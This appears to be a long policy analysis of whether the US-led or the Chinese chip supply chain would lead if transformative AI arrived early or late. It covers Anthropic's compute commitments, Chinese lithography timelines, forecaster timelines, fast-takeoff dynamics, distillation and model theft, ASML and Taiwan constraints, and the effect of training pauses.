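Anthropic's commitments give an idea of how much growth the American buildout needs. EconoTimes reports that the company has promised to spend $900.9 billion, almost all of it on computing, including $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The spending due by then averages about $108 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. To keep earning $1.70 per dollar of computing, the company would need an average of about $184 billion a year in revenue. Its target for 2028 is $190–200 billion, according to PYMNTS, so the commitments make sense only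 if revenue grows roughly as planned.

It is too early to tell whether early transformative AI would favour the US-led supply chain. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter and that investors cut their forecasts of its annualised revenue for the end of the year to about $74 billion. Anthropic passed that level in October, but it also warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*).

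The supply of chips is a further limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can grow quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. After that, they could keep scaling only if AI transformed the economy. Patel's argument works without AGI for the late 2020s, but by the 2030s it would need something close to transformative AI.

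### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes two scenarios in which transformative AI has arrived by 2028. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American labs release in 2028. In the second, the United States leaves the gaps in its chip controls open or loosens them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

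Anthropic expects China's chip industry to be weak in both outcomes, with an independent Chinese supply chain playing almost no part in either by 2028. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the second outcome, China keeps up by importing, smuggling or renting American chips and by copying American models. It also sells older Chinese hardware abroad, which it can spare because American chips meet some of its own demand.

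The paper also makes the strongest claim about the fourth premise. More computing allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and as AI does more of the research, better models help build their successors. Anthropic believes this turns a lead in chips into a durable lead in AI. Theft and imitation might still erode such a lead, and Chinese labs have so far stayed close.

A lead of 12 to 24 months looks optimistic. Anthropic cites a study that expects the United States to have about 11 times China's computing if it tightens controls. IFP's estimate implies that each doubling of the computing advantage adds roughly three months to the lead, so the United States would be about 11 months ahead, even without distillation. A lead of 24 months would take well over 100 times as much computing. Anthropic would presumably reply that this relationship changes once AI speeds up research.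 That is possible, but the paper gives no calculation.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these proposals. Chinese models are cheaper competitors to its own, and it asks the US government to restrict Chinese developers' access to chips, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. A forecast of transformative AI by 2028 also helps to justify Anthropic's spending on computing. These interests don't make the paper wrong, but its forecasts deserve more caution than its figures. Its figure for Huawei in 2026, for example, agrees with Epoch AI's.

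Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticises Anthropic's 2028 date in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive warned of transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and sixteen months later the company wrote about 2028. Ding also disputes the claim in Anthropic's paper that armies could put new AI capabilities to use within weeks. He has found that general-purpose technologies spread slowly, and that electricity took decades to change how armies worked.

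Ding's historical evidence applies better to armies and whole economies than to AI labs, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. Anthropic's revenue also suggests that businesses are adopting AI much faster than they once adopted electricity. But Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the benefits of export controls shrink and the risk that they speed up China's independence in chips matters more.

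The AI Futures Project largely agrees with him about that case. It concedes that China will be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion, its term for the takeoff, doesn't happen until the 2030s.

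## Would China lead in chips if transformative AI came in the mid-2030s or later?

China probably would not lead in chips in the mid-2030s. By then it could have its own scanners and a much larger chip industry, but it would need several more years of faster growth to overtake the US-led supply chain. China is likely to lead before 2040 only if American investment collapses.

Dylan Patel, who made the case for such a crossover in his March 2026 interview, expects China to scale up its toolmaking over the next five to ten years. He sees no reason why it couldn't "catch up drastically" if AI takes long enough, but he wouldn't name a year in which Chinese production would overtake everyone else's. His firm bases its forecasts on land purchases, permits and equipment orders, which are very little help in predicting 2035.

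### What would let China overtake

As long as Chinese fabs need ASML's scanners, foreign governments can limit their growth. A good Chinese scanner would remove that limit, and expansion would then depend mainly on how much Beijing was willing to spend. Patel takes it for granted that China will try to make a million wafers a month on a single process node, which no company does yet.

Having the whole supply chain in one country could also help China by making coordination easier. Rhodium Group calls China the only nation with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency in everything AI needs, from minerals to finished devices. The Chinese government can order a fab to test a domestic scanner, whereas the US has to negotiate with the Netherlands over who may buy Dutch ones. So far, though, Chinese coordination is still largely an aspiration. The Business Times' *China’s top chip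 bosses urge supportive policies to create ‘China’s ASML’* (2026) reports that the executives behind the proposal for a Chinese ASML wanted a single body to allocate money and staff. The government's five-year roadmap didn't mention lithography machines specifically.

Once China had the chips, it would have enough electricity to run them without delay. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice as much as the United States, partly by running its coal plants for more hours. Because Huawei's chips are less efficient, that electricity would provide as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, which would still be enough to match the United States.

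The price of electricity matters much less than the supply. A one-gigawatt data centre running constantly uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. At $80 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $700 million, compared with $10–13 billion a year to rent the computing. If Chinese electricity cost half as much but Chinese chips needed 2.5 times as much of it, a Chinese operator would pay 25% more for electricity per unit of computing. Cheap construction also helps less in chipmaking than in most industries, because machines make up most of the cost of an advanced fab.

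If data centres earned poor returns, American investment could slump, which might also help China take the lead. TSMC would build fewer fabs and ASML would sell fewer machines, while Chinese state funds could keep investing. But a slump would hurt China too, because it could bring down the high memory prices behind CXMT's profits. And the existing American data centres and TSMC fabs would remain.

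### Solar panels, batteries and screens

China has overtaken foreign competitors in other industries where their lead once looked secure. It makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, about three quarters of its lithium-ion batteries and most of its LCD screens. Large subsidies, a huge home market and a willingness to accept low profits helped in all three.

However, Chinese companies in these industries could buy foreign production machines while they learned. Early Chinese solar companies bought equipment from Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Chinese screen makers still print their circuits with exposure machines from Nikon and Canon, so China leads in LCD screens without an independent supply chain. In advanced chips, China would have to develop the machines as well as the factories.

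The battery industry is the closest precedent for Beijing's current rules on chipmaking tools. In the late 2010s, the government effectively limited its electric-car subsidies to cars with batteries from approved suppliers, which excluded the leading South Korean makers. This gave Chinese companies a protected market in which to improve. But a mediocre battery only shortens a car's range, whereas a mediocre scanner can ruin most of the chips on a wafer.

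Solar panels and LCD screens also changed slowly enough for a cheaper producer to catch up. When Chinese companies flooded the LCD market, South Korean companies moved to OLED screens and kept their lead there for years. In the US-led chip supply chain, TSMC and Samsung are already moving most of their advanced capacity to 2 nm and below, so a Chinese company that became the cheapest producer of 7 nm chips would still be selling a much older product.

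Chinese solar companies also grew by exporting, especially to Europe. Huawei has tried to sell small numbers of Ascend AI chips in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but Rhodium Group reports that these efforts faltered under the threat of American retaliation. China's home market alone could support a big chip industry, but probably not one that outproduces everyone else.

Precedents within the chip industry are more useful. China's share of global production of older chips rose from about 17% in 2015 to 40% in 2025, according to Rhodium Group, which expects it to reach roughly half by 2030. In flash memory, YMTC went from nothing to 13% of the world market in about a decade, despite American sanctions in 2022. CXMT's share of DRAM capacity grew from 10% to over 16% in about two years. These companies did most of this with foreign scanners, and flash memory doesn't need the most advanced ones.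 Their record suggests China can expand very quickly once it has the machines, but it is little evidence of how soon China will be able to make them.

### From a good scanner to a lead

Even a good scanner takes time to bring into production. According to Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* (2026), a chipmaker usually spends about a year comparing a completely new scanner with its ASML machines before ordering more, and at least another year approving it for each layer of a chip. China would then have to build enough scanners to catch up with the hundreds that ASML has already delivered elsewhere. The AI Futures Project lists the number China would need as an open question.

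A simple growth calculation gives an idea of the delay:

years to crossover = ln(gap) / ln((1 + Chinese growth) / (1 + US growth))

Brown and Khan's study implies that in 2035 China would make about a tenth as much AI computing power as the United States without further scanner imports, or a little over a third as much if it kept importing. If Chinese output then grew by 50% a year and American output by 20%, China's output relative to America's would rise by 25% a year, and China would need a little over ten years to close a tenfold gap. The 50% rate is slightly faster than the 46% Goldman Sachs forecasts for China's advanced wafers up to 2035.

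| US growth after 2035 | China overtakes, starting from a tenth | China overtakes, starting from a third |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 2052 | 2043 |
| 20% a year | 2046 | 2040 |
| 5% a year | 2042 | 2039 |

These dates are optimistic for China, because output growth of 50% a year would be hard to sustain. If growth came only from additional scanners, a fleet of 300 would need 150 more in the first year, 225 in the second and about 340 in the third. Even the first year's 150 is more than ASML ships worldwide. If China added 100 scanners a year, as Patel guesses, the fleet would grow by a third in the first year but only a fifth in the third. China could get some of the remaining growth from better yields and chip designs, and much more if it mastered EUV.

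The US-led chain would also get more chips out of each machine. Techzine's *Calls for a 'Chinese ASML' are growing louder* reports that ASML has reached 1,000 watts with its EUV light source, which could increase chip production by 50% by 2030. The output China would have to match could therefore grow even if ASML sold no new machines.

China could gain a lot from AI without leading in chips. In Rhodium Group's worst scenario for the United States in 2035, China makes a breakthrough in EUV, but most of its advantage comes from selling cheap robots, cars and network equipment, and from the data they collect. The scenario is not a prediction, but it describes a more plausible route to Chinese leadership by 2035 than outproducing TSMC.

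### When do forecasters expect AI?

Whether any of this matters depends on when transformative AI arrives, and forecasters disagree about that by decades. They also forecast different things.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, each at least a year earlier than his forecast from three months before.

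In its next update, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. It now makes three estimates of the date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers, AI companies' revenue and the length of the tasks AI can complete. All three gave similar dates, but the group chose the inputs itself and admits that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

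In late October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gave a median date of November 2030 for the announcement of the first "general AI", with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. Their definition doesn't match transformative AI well. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* explains that it requires robotics, which AI may not need to transform research or office work, but doesn't require AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights. The forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

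The latest forecasts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), come from a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts. The paper defines AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, was 2047. Including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century moves the experts' median to the late 2050s.

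| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028 |
| Automated coder (Lifland) | Mid-2030 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | November 2030 |
| Large-scale 7 nm production with Chinese DUV | 2032–2038 |
| Large-scale 5 nm production with Chinese EUV | 2037–2044 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 (expert panel) | 2050 |

The panel may be too cautious about near-term progress. It expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

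Another question in the same survey comes closer to transformative AI. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to agriculture's or greater, and another 35% that it would be comparable to electricity's. An industrial revolution probably falls between those levels. The panel therefore seems to think that AI could transform the world well before it meets the institute's strict definition of AGI.

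### Which is likely to come first?

A rough calculation can combine the AI forecasts with the lithography ranges. Let F(t) be the chance that AI has arrived by the start of year t. For Chinese DUV, give a 25% chance to 2032, 50% to 2035 and 25% to 2038. If the two dates are independent, then:

chance that AI comes first = 0.25 × F(2032) + 0.5 × F(2035) + 0.25 × F(2038)

The calculation for EUV is the same but uses 2037, 2040 and 2044. The weights are illustrative. The calculation interpolates linearly between published dates and assumes that the chances from Metaculus and Halstead rise by one percentage point a year after their last published date. For DUV, the Metaculus chances give 0.25 × 55% + 0.5 × 67% + 0.25 × 76%, or 66%.

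| AI forecast | AI by 2032 | AI by 2035 | AI by 2038 | AI before Chinese DUV | AI before Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (Halstead) | 68% | 80% | 83% | 78% | 85% |
| General AI (Metaculus) | 55% | 67% | 76% | 66% | 78% |
| AGI (expert panel) | 9% | 14% | 18% | 14% | 22% |

Estimates of whether China will have its own scanners in time depend far more on the choice of AI forecast than on the details of Chinese lithography. Moving every DUV date three years later would raise the Metaculus result from 66% to 75%, and moving every date three years earlier would lower it to 52%. Replacing Metaculus with the expert panel lowers the result from 66% to 14%.

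The rows give estimates for different events. An automated coder would transform software companies but might take years longer to transform the economy. If transformative AI came two years after the automated coder, Halstead's figures would imply a 71% chance that AI came before Chinese DUV, rather than 78%. But the experts' definition of AGI is so demanding that transformative AI could come much earlier than AGI.

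The arrival dates of transformative AI and Chinese DUV may not be independent. The AI Futures Project expects AI to help with Chinese lithography by writing machine software, improving simulations and running automated laboratories, though physical experiments would still limit the pace. Early AI progress could therefore speed up work on Chinese scanners, and an AI slump could delay it by making the scanners less urgent. If the two dates tend to move together, forecasters should be more confident in whichever order they already expect.

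Even if China mass-produces chips with its own DUV scanners before transformative AI arrives, it may not lead in chips by then. Overtaking the US-led chain would take several more years, even on the faster assumptions in the growth table.

### Too late or beside the point?

On one view, policies meant to influence where chips are made will achieve little, whenever transformative AI comes. If it comes within two or three years, new fabs and bans on chipmaking tools will come too late to affect it. If it doesn't come until the late 2030s, China will have had time to replace what it can't buy. In the meantime, chips will go to whoever pays most for them, and the countries that use AI best will gain the most from it.

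A fab that a government subsidises today will make few chips before about 2030, but controls on finished chips can change within a year or two which companies are able to train large models. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 should therefore care much more about chip sales, smuggling and rented computing than about lithography scanners.

The dilemma also leaves out the years in between. By the same rough interpolation, Metaculus forecasters see about a 35% chance that general AI will arrive between 2029 and 2034. A 2026 ban on scanner sales would have begun to reduce Chinese output by then, and Chinese scanners would probably not yet have made up for the loss. The AI Futures Project went further in 2025, claiming that good enforcement of the controls could preserve a strong American lead until 2035 and beyond, while poor enforcement could let it shrink to almost nothing by 2030.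 The second claim now looks too pessimistic, since the American lead in computing has been growing.

The comparison with ordinary traded goods is the weakest part of the argument. Chips can be smuggled, so controls on them work partly by raising their price. Advanced lithography scanners are much easier to control, because they are enormous and come almost entirely from one company. Renting chips is an imperfect substitute for owning them, since the host country can cut off access. Buyers can't easily check a chip for hidden backdoors, so American and Chinese companies won't treat each other's chips as interchangeable.

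The argument is stronger for AI that arrives after 2035. By then, Chinese investment could have undone much of the effect of today's controls, and a country that adopted AI slowly could waste a large advantage in chips. But scanners last for decades, so a shortage in the early 2030s would leave China with a smaller fleet for years. Chip production policy would still affect the balance in 2038, though less than in 2032.

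## Does a fast takeoff favour whoever already has the infrastructure?

In AI research, a fast takeoff probably favours whoever already has the chips, but it may not favour them in the industrial growth that could follow. Dylan Patel says a fab takes two to three years to build, so a takeoff of under two years would end before either side could plan and open a new one. In 2026 the United States had between ten and thirty times as much AI computing power as China, depending on what analysts counted. To come out ahead, China would have to get much more from its own fabs, expand its factories faster than the United States, take American models, or benefit from something going wrong on the American side.

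### How much could AI speed up Chinese chipmaking?

AI could do the work of many capable engineers for Chinese toolmakers. The AI Futures Project notes that EUV machines rely on millions of lines of code, which coding agents could already help to write. Software also runs the measuring tools and calculates how to distort the pattern on a mask so that it prints correctly. More advanced AI could learn more from each experiment.

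None of this removes the need for physical trials. An AI may design a better mirror quickly, but a factory still has to polish and coat it, and engineers still have to print thousands of wafers to find the rarest faults. If AI speeds up only the thinking, the time it saves depends on how much of the work is thinking:

years needed = years without AI × (physical share + thinking share ÷ AI speed-up)

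The AI Futures Project's central estimate for large-scale 7 nm production with Chinese DUV scanners is 2035, about nine years from 2026. If AI made the thinking ten times as fast, the nine years would shrink as follows:

| Share of the work that is thinking | Years needed with AI |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 75% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 1.7 |

Only the last case fits into a fast takeoff, and 90% is hard to believe when chipmakers normally need about two years to test and approve a new scanner. But nobody has measured the share, and the calculation may understate China's prospects because it keeps physical trials at their present speed. A government in a hurry could run many trials in parallel, but it would need many scanners, and Aishengna plans to make only about 20 in 2027.

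Materials could cause further delays. The AI Futures Project puts Chinese producers' share below 1% even for KrF and ArF photoresists, and those producers have barely begun research on EUV photoresists. An AI can suggest a new formula, but a fab still has to test it by coating, exposing and etching wafers.

AI would probably help sooner in the fabs China already has, because they produce plenty of data and can raise their yields without new scanners. If SMIC's yield is about 40%, it could get at most 2.5 times as many good chips from the same wafers. CXMT's HBM yield is about 25%, so it could get up to four times as many good stacks. TSMC's yield is around 80%, so it could get at most a quarter more good chips. Better yields would narrow the gap in output, but a large gap would remain even if Chinese yields were perfect.

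Companies in the US-led chain will also use AI, and theirs will probably be better. They can run more copies of it and have data from hundreds of scanners in daily use. However, copying a machine that works may take less intelligence than improving the best one, since patents and papers already contain many of the answers. Chinese scanners could therefore catch up with ASML's even while Chinese AI fell further behind. That would help China a great deal in a takeoff of five years or more, but in a takeoff of a year or two, China might end up with a good design and only a few machines.

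### What if factories matter more than data centres?

An AI that can do any remote job can also control a robot, and robots can build more robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculated how fast such an economy could grow. He used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, and assumed that machines do all the work and technology stays the same. Physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it makes. Investing more of that output in factories would achieve little without workers to staff them.

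The boom would start slowly, because the world has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. A takeoff of under two years would therefore end before either country's factories had grown much.

China's industrial base could still matter afterwards. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. By the same arithmetic, a country with a smaller industrial base needs a certain head start to make up for it:

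head start needed = doubling time × log₂(rival's industrial base ÷ own industrial base)

China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025. If its whole industrial base is larger by the same factor and output doubles every year, the United States would need a head start of about 15 months to offset that advantage. Binder expects output to double closer to every two years if both countries gave up fossil fuels, which would raise the required head start to two and a half years. The best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind American ones in 2026, so China could reach advanced AI second and still end up with more factories.

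Electricity is a crude measure of industry, and the calculation assumes that both economies grow equally fast. If the United States could count on factories in Japan, South Korea and Germany, it would need less of a head start. But China might allow automation sooner. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out in some places and push it to others that permit it. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments have a structural advantage in this kind of growth.

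Chips could hold China back here too. China can't yet make a good immersion scanner, and it can't buy one at any price if foreign governments forbid the sale. Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. That seems to favour China, whose chips are expensive, but his model describes an economy that can make every machine it needs.

Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years. If each robot needed as much computing power as one H100, they would together need well over the roughly 10 million H100-equivalents that China's industry ministry plans for 2030. The requirement may be far lower. Patel expects robots to get much of their planning from large models in data centres, which can serve many robots at once.

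### Copies, stolen models and rented chips

China doesn't need to develop the best AI if it can copy it through distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of those companies' AI strategy. Moonshot, for example, allegedly took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The companies get around American restrictions partly through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations".

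Some of the agencies' details look wrong. They say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. China rejects the accusations and has threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

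It is hard to tell how much the Chinese labs gained from distillation. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the improvements "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't quantify them precisely. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation had halved the American lead. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the best open models are probably also about six and a half months behind.

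A fast takeoff would make distillation less useful. Patel expects it to become harder as American companies sell finished work and stop showing the reasoning behind it. They could also keep their best models for their own research. Chinese labs buy records of other people's conversations with American models, which is difficult to prevent, but nobody can sell them conversations with a model used only inside the company that built it. Distillation also takes time. If AI research went 25 times as fast as today, as in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, a two-month delay would equal about four years of progress at the present pace.

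Theft is a more serious threat, because a stolen model is an exact copy. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that foreign spies could get into American AI data centres. But the thieves would still need chips. When AI does all the research, a project with three times as much computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so it could improve the same model about three times as fast, as long as the additional researchers and experiments remain equally useful. The original developer would soon pull ahead again unless China could keep stealing. Klein likewise told Fox News that advanced chips still "very much matter".

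To compete in research, China may need only enough chips for one lab, rather than as many as the United States has. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argues that China could probably keep pace with the largest American clusters by assembling clusters of up to a million chips, but he expects this to stop working around 2030, when training a single leading model could take several million. In this one respect, an early takeoff might suit China better than a later one. But China has not yet concentrated anything close to a million chips in one cluster.

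The US government could cut Chinese companies off from the American chips they rent abroad, but it would first have to notice how they were using the chips. Harithas thinks the United States may learn of major Chinese advances only one to two years after they happen, so a fast takeoff could be over before the government responded.

### ASML's limits and Taiwan's fabs

The US-led chain can't expand quickly either. In March 2026 Patel estimated that ASML could make about 70 EUV machines that year, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. The company sold 17 in the third quarter, an annual rate of 68, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML expects demand for its scanners to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and some customers are already asking about machines for 2030.

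Patel also calculated that chipmakers need about three and a half EUV machines to supply one gigawatt of AI chips a year. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 wafers at 5 nm and 170,000 memory wafers, which together require roughly 2 million EUV exposures. A machine that prints 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year.

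Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs around $50 billion, so AI companies could easily afford to pay ASML more, but ASML couldn't expand quickly. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on the optics, and nobody can train more of them in a few months. Suppliers have also been through many booms and slumps, so they are reluctant to build as much capacity as AI companies say they need.

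In a takeoff that lasted through 2026 and 2027, ASML would add about 150 EUV machines to the 250 to 300 that chipmakers already had, raising their EUV capacity by only 50–60%, not counting any gains in speed. Such slow expansion does little to help China in a short takeoff, because if neither side can expand much, both keep roughly the shares they started with. ASML's limits would matter more over five or ten years, when China could add machines of its own.

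The dependence on Taiwan is a greater weakness. *America's Superintelligence Project* estimates that moving chip production and packaging from there to the United States would take years. ASML's sales suggest that production will stay concentrated in Asia. Taiwan and South Korea accounted for 63% of its equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, China for 23% and the United States for 13%.

Patel thinks that without Taiwan's fabs, the rest of the US-led chain might add only 10 or 20 gigawatts of AI computing a year by the end of the decade, instead of hundreds. Flying TSMC's engineers to Arizona would save their knowledge, but they would need years to rebuild the capacity. Lithography machines contain chips from Taiwan, so ASML would have trouble making replacements. China would then have the more complete supply chain.

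Even then, China would not immediately have more computing power than the United States, whose data centres would keep running. Intel and Samsung could still supply 10 to 20 million H100-equivalents a year, assuming about a million per gigawatt, which is close to today's average. Huawei's figure for 2026 is 880,000. The United States would probably keep its lead through a two-year takeoff, unless the economic crisis that Patel expects made it impossible to run the data centres. It could well lose the lead in a longer takeoff.

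### How much lead does a pause cost?

American companies have already slowed down voluntarily. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic reported pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause that would last until it had better safeguards.

If rivals keep working, a complete stop shortens the leader's lead by the length of the stop. Two weeks would take away about 7% of a lead of six and a half months, and three months would take away almost half. The actual pauses probably shortened the lead by less, because they covered only part of each company's work. Other American companies could continue, and TSMC kept making chips. A pause can also slow Chinese labs, because it leaves them with fewer new models to copy.

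The leader would give up far more progress by pausing during a takeoff than by pausing now. If AI research were going 25 times as fast as today, a one-month stop would give up about two years of progress at the present pace. The risk depends on the rival's speed. A rival still working at today's speed would catch up by only a month's worth of progress, while one in the middle of its own takeoff could catch up by years. The leader can therefore pause most safely before its rivals' research accelerates.

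Restrictions on automated factories could be much more damaging than a pause in research. If the United States banned such factories for three years while Chinese output doubled every year, China's industrial base would grow eightfold with no comparable growth in the United States. An agreement to stop would avoid this, but Binder thinks every other country would have to join, because any of them could become much richer by allowing automated factories.

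### Would a rival let the lead grow?

A government that expected to fall hopelessly behind might try to stop the leader before that happened, and it would have more reason to act early the more convincing the leader's advantage looked. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* describes what such a government would have to fear: hacking that cripples its armed forces, missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, and robot factories that turn out millions of interceptors.

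The infrastructure that gives the United States its lead is also a target. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which China could use for surveillance or sabotage. But sabotage alone would be unlikely to produce parity. If the United States has 16 times as much computing as China, an attacker would have to disable 94% of it. Stopping a single leading project would be much easier, but China would then face the other American companies and an alarmed American government.

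Attacking or blockading Taiwan would do more lasting damage to the US-led supply chain, but it would be a poor way to stop a fast takeoff because the chips already in American data centres would still work. China would also risk a war with the United States and lose its own supply of chips from Taiwan. A slow takeoff might make such an attack more tempting, because there would be time for the loss of new chips to have an effect.

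It is unclear whether a fast takeoff makes conflict more likely overall. It raises the stakes but leaves a rival less time to notice and respond. Secrecy could help the leader avoid an attack, and Harithas expects China to hide its own breakthroughs for the same reason. But a government that knows its rival is hiding things may assume the worst. There is little evidence to settle the question, and the argument rests almost entirely on governments' incentives. As far as is publicly known, Beijing has so far answered American chip restrictions with trade measures, not attacks on data centres or fabs.

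### When the claim holds

A fast takeoff would favour the United States and its partners under these conditions:

- It begins while they still have most of the world's AI chips, and it ends within about two years.
- Computing decides the outcome. If industrial output does, the United States needs a head start of more than a year, or allies whose factories make up the difference.
- American companies can keep their best models from being copied or stolen, and Washington can cut off rented chips in time.
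- The United States doesn't spend its lead on pauses that China doesn't match.
- No attack disables most of the American data centres. Taiwan's fabs matter less in so short a time, but they become essential if the takeoff lasts longer than expected.

The condition about industry is the most doubtful, because yearly doubling would require a 15-month lead in models, and the American lead in 2026 was less than half that. If a fast takeoff began only in the late 2030s, the US-led side would probably still have the most chips, but its margin would be smaller if China had spent the intervening years importing or building scanners.
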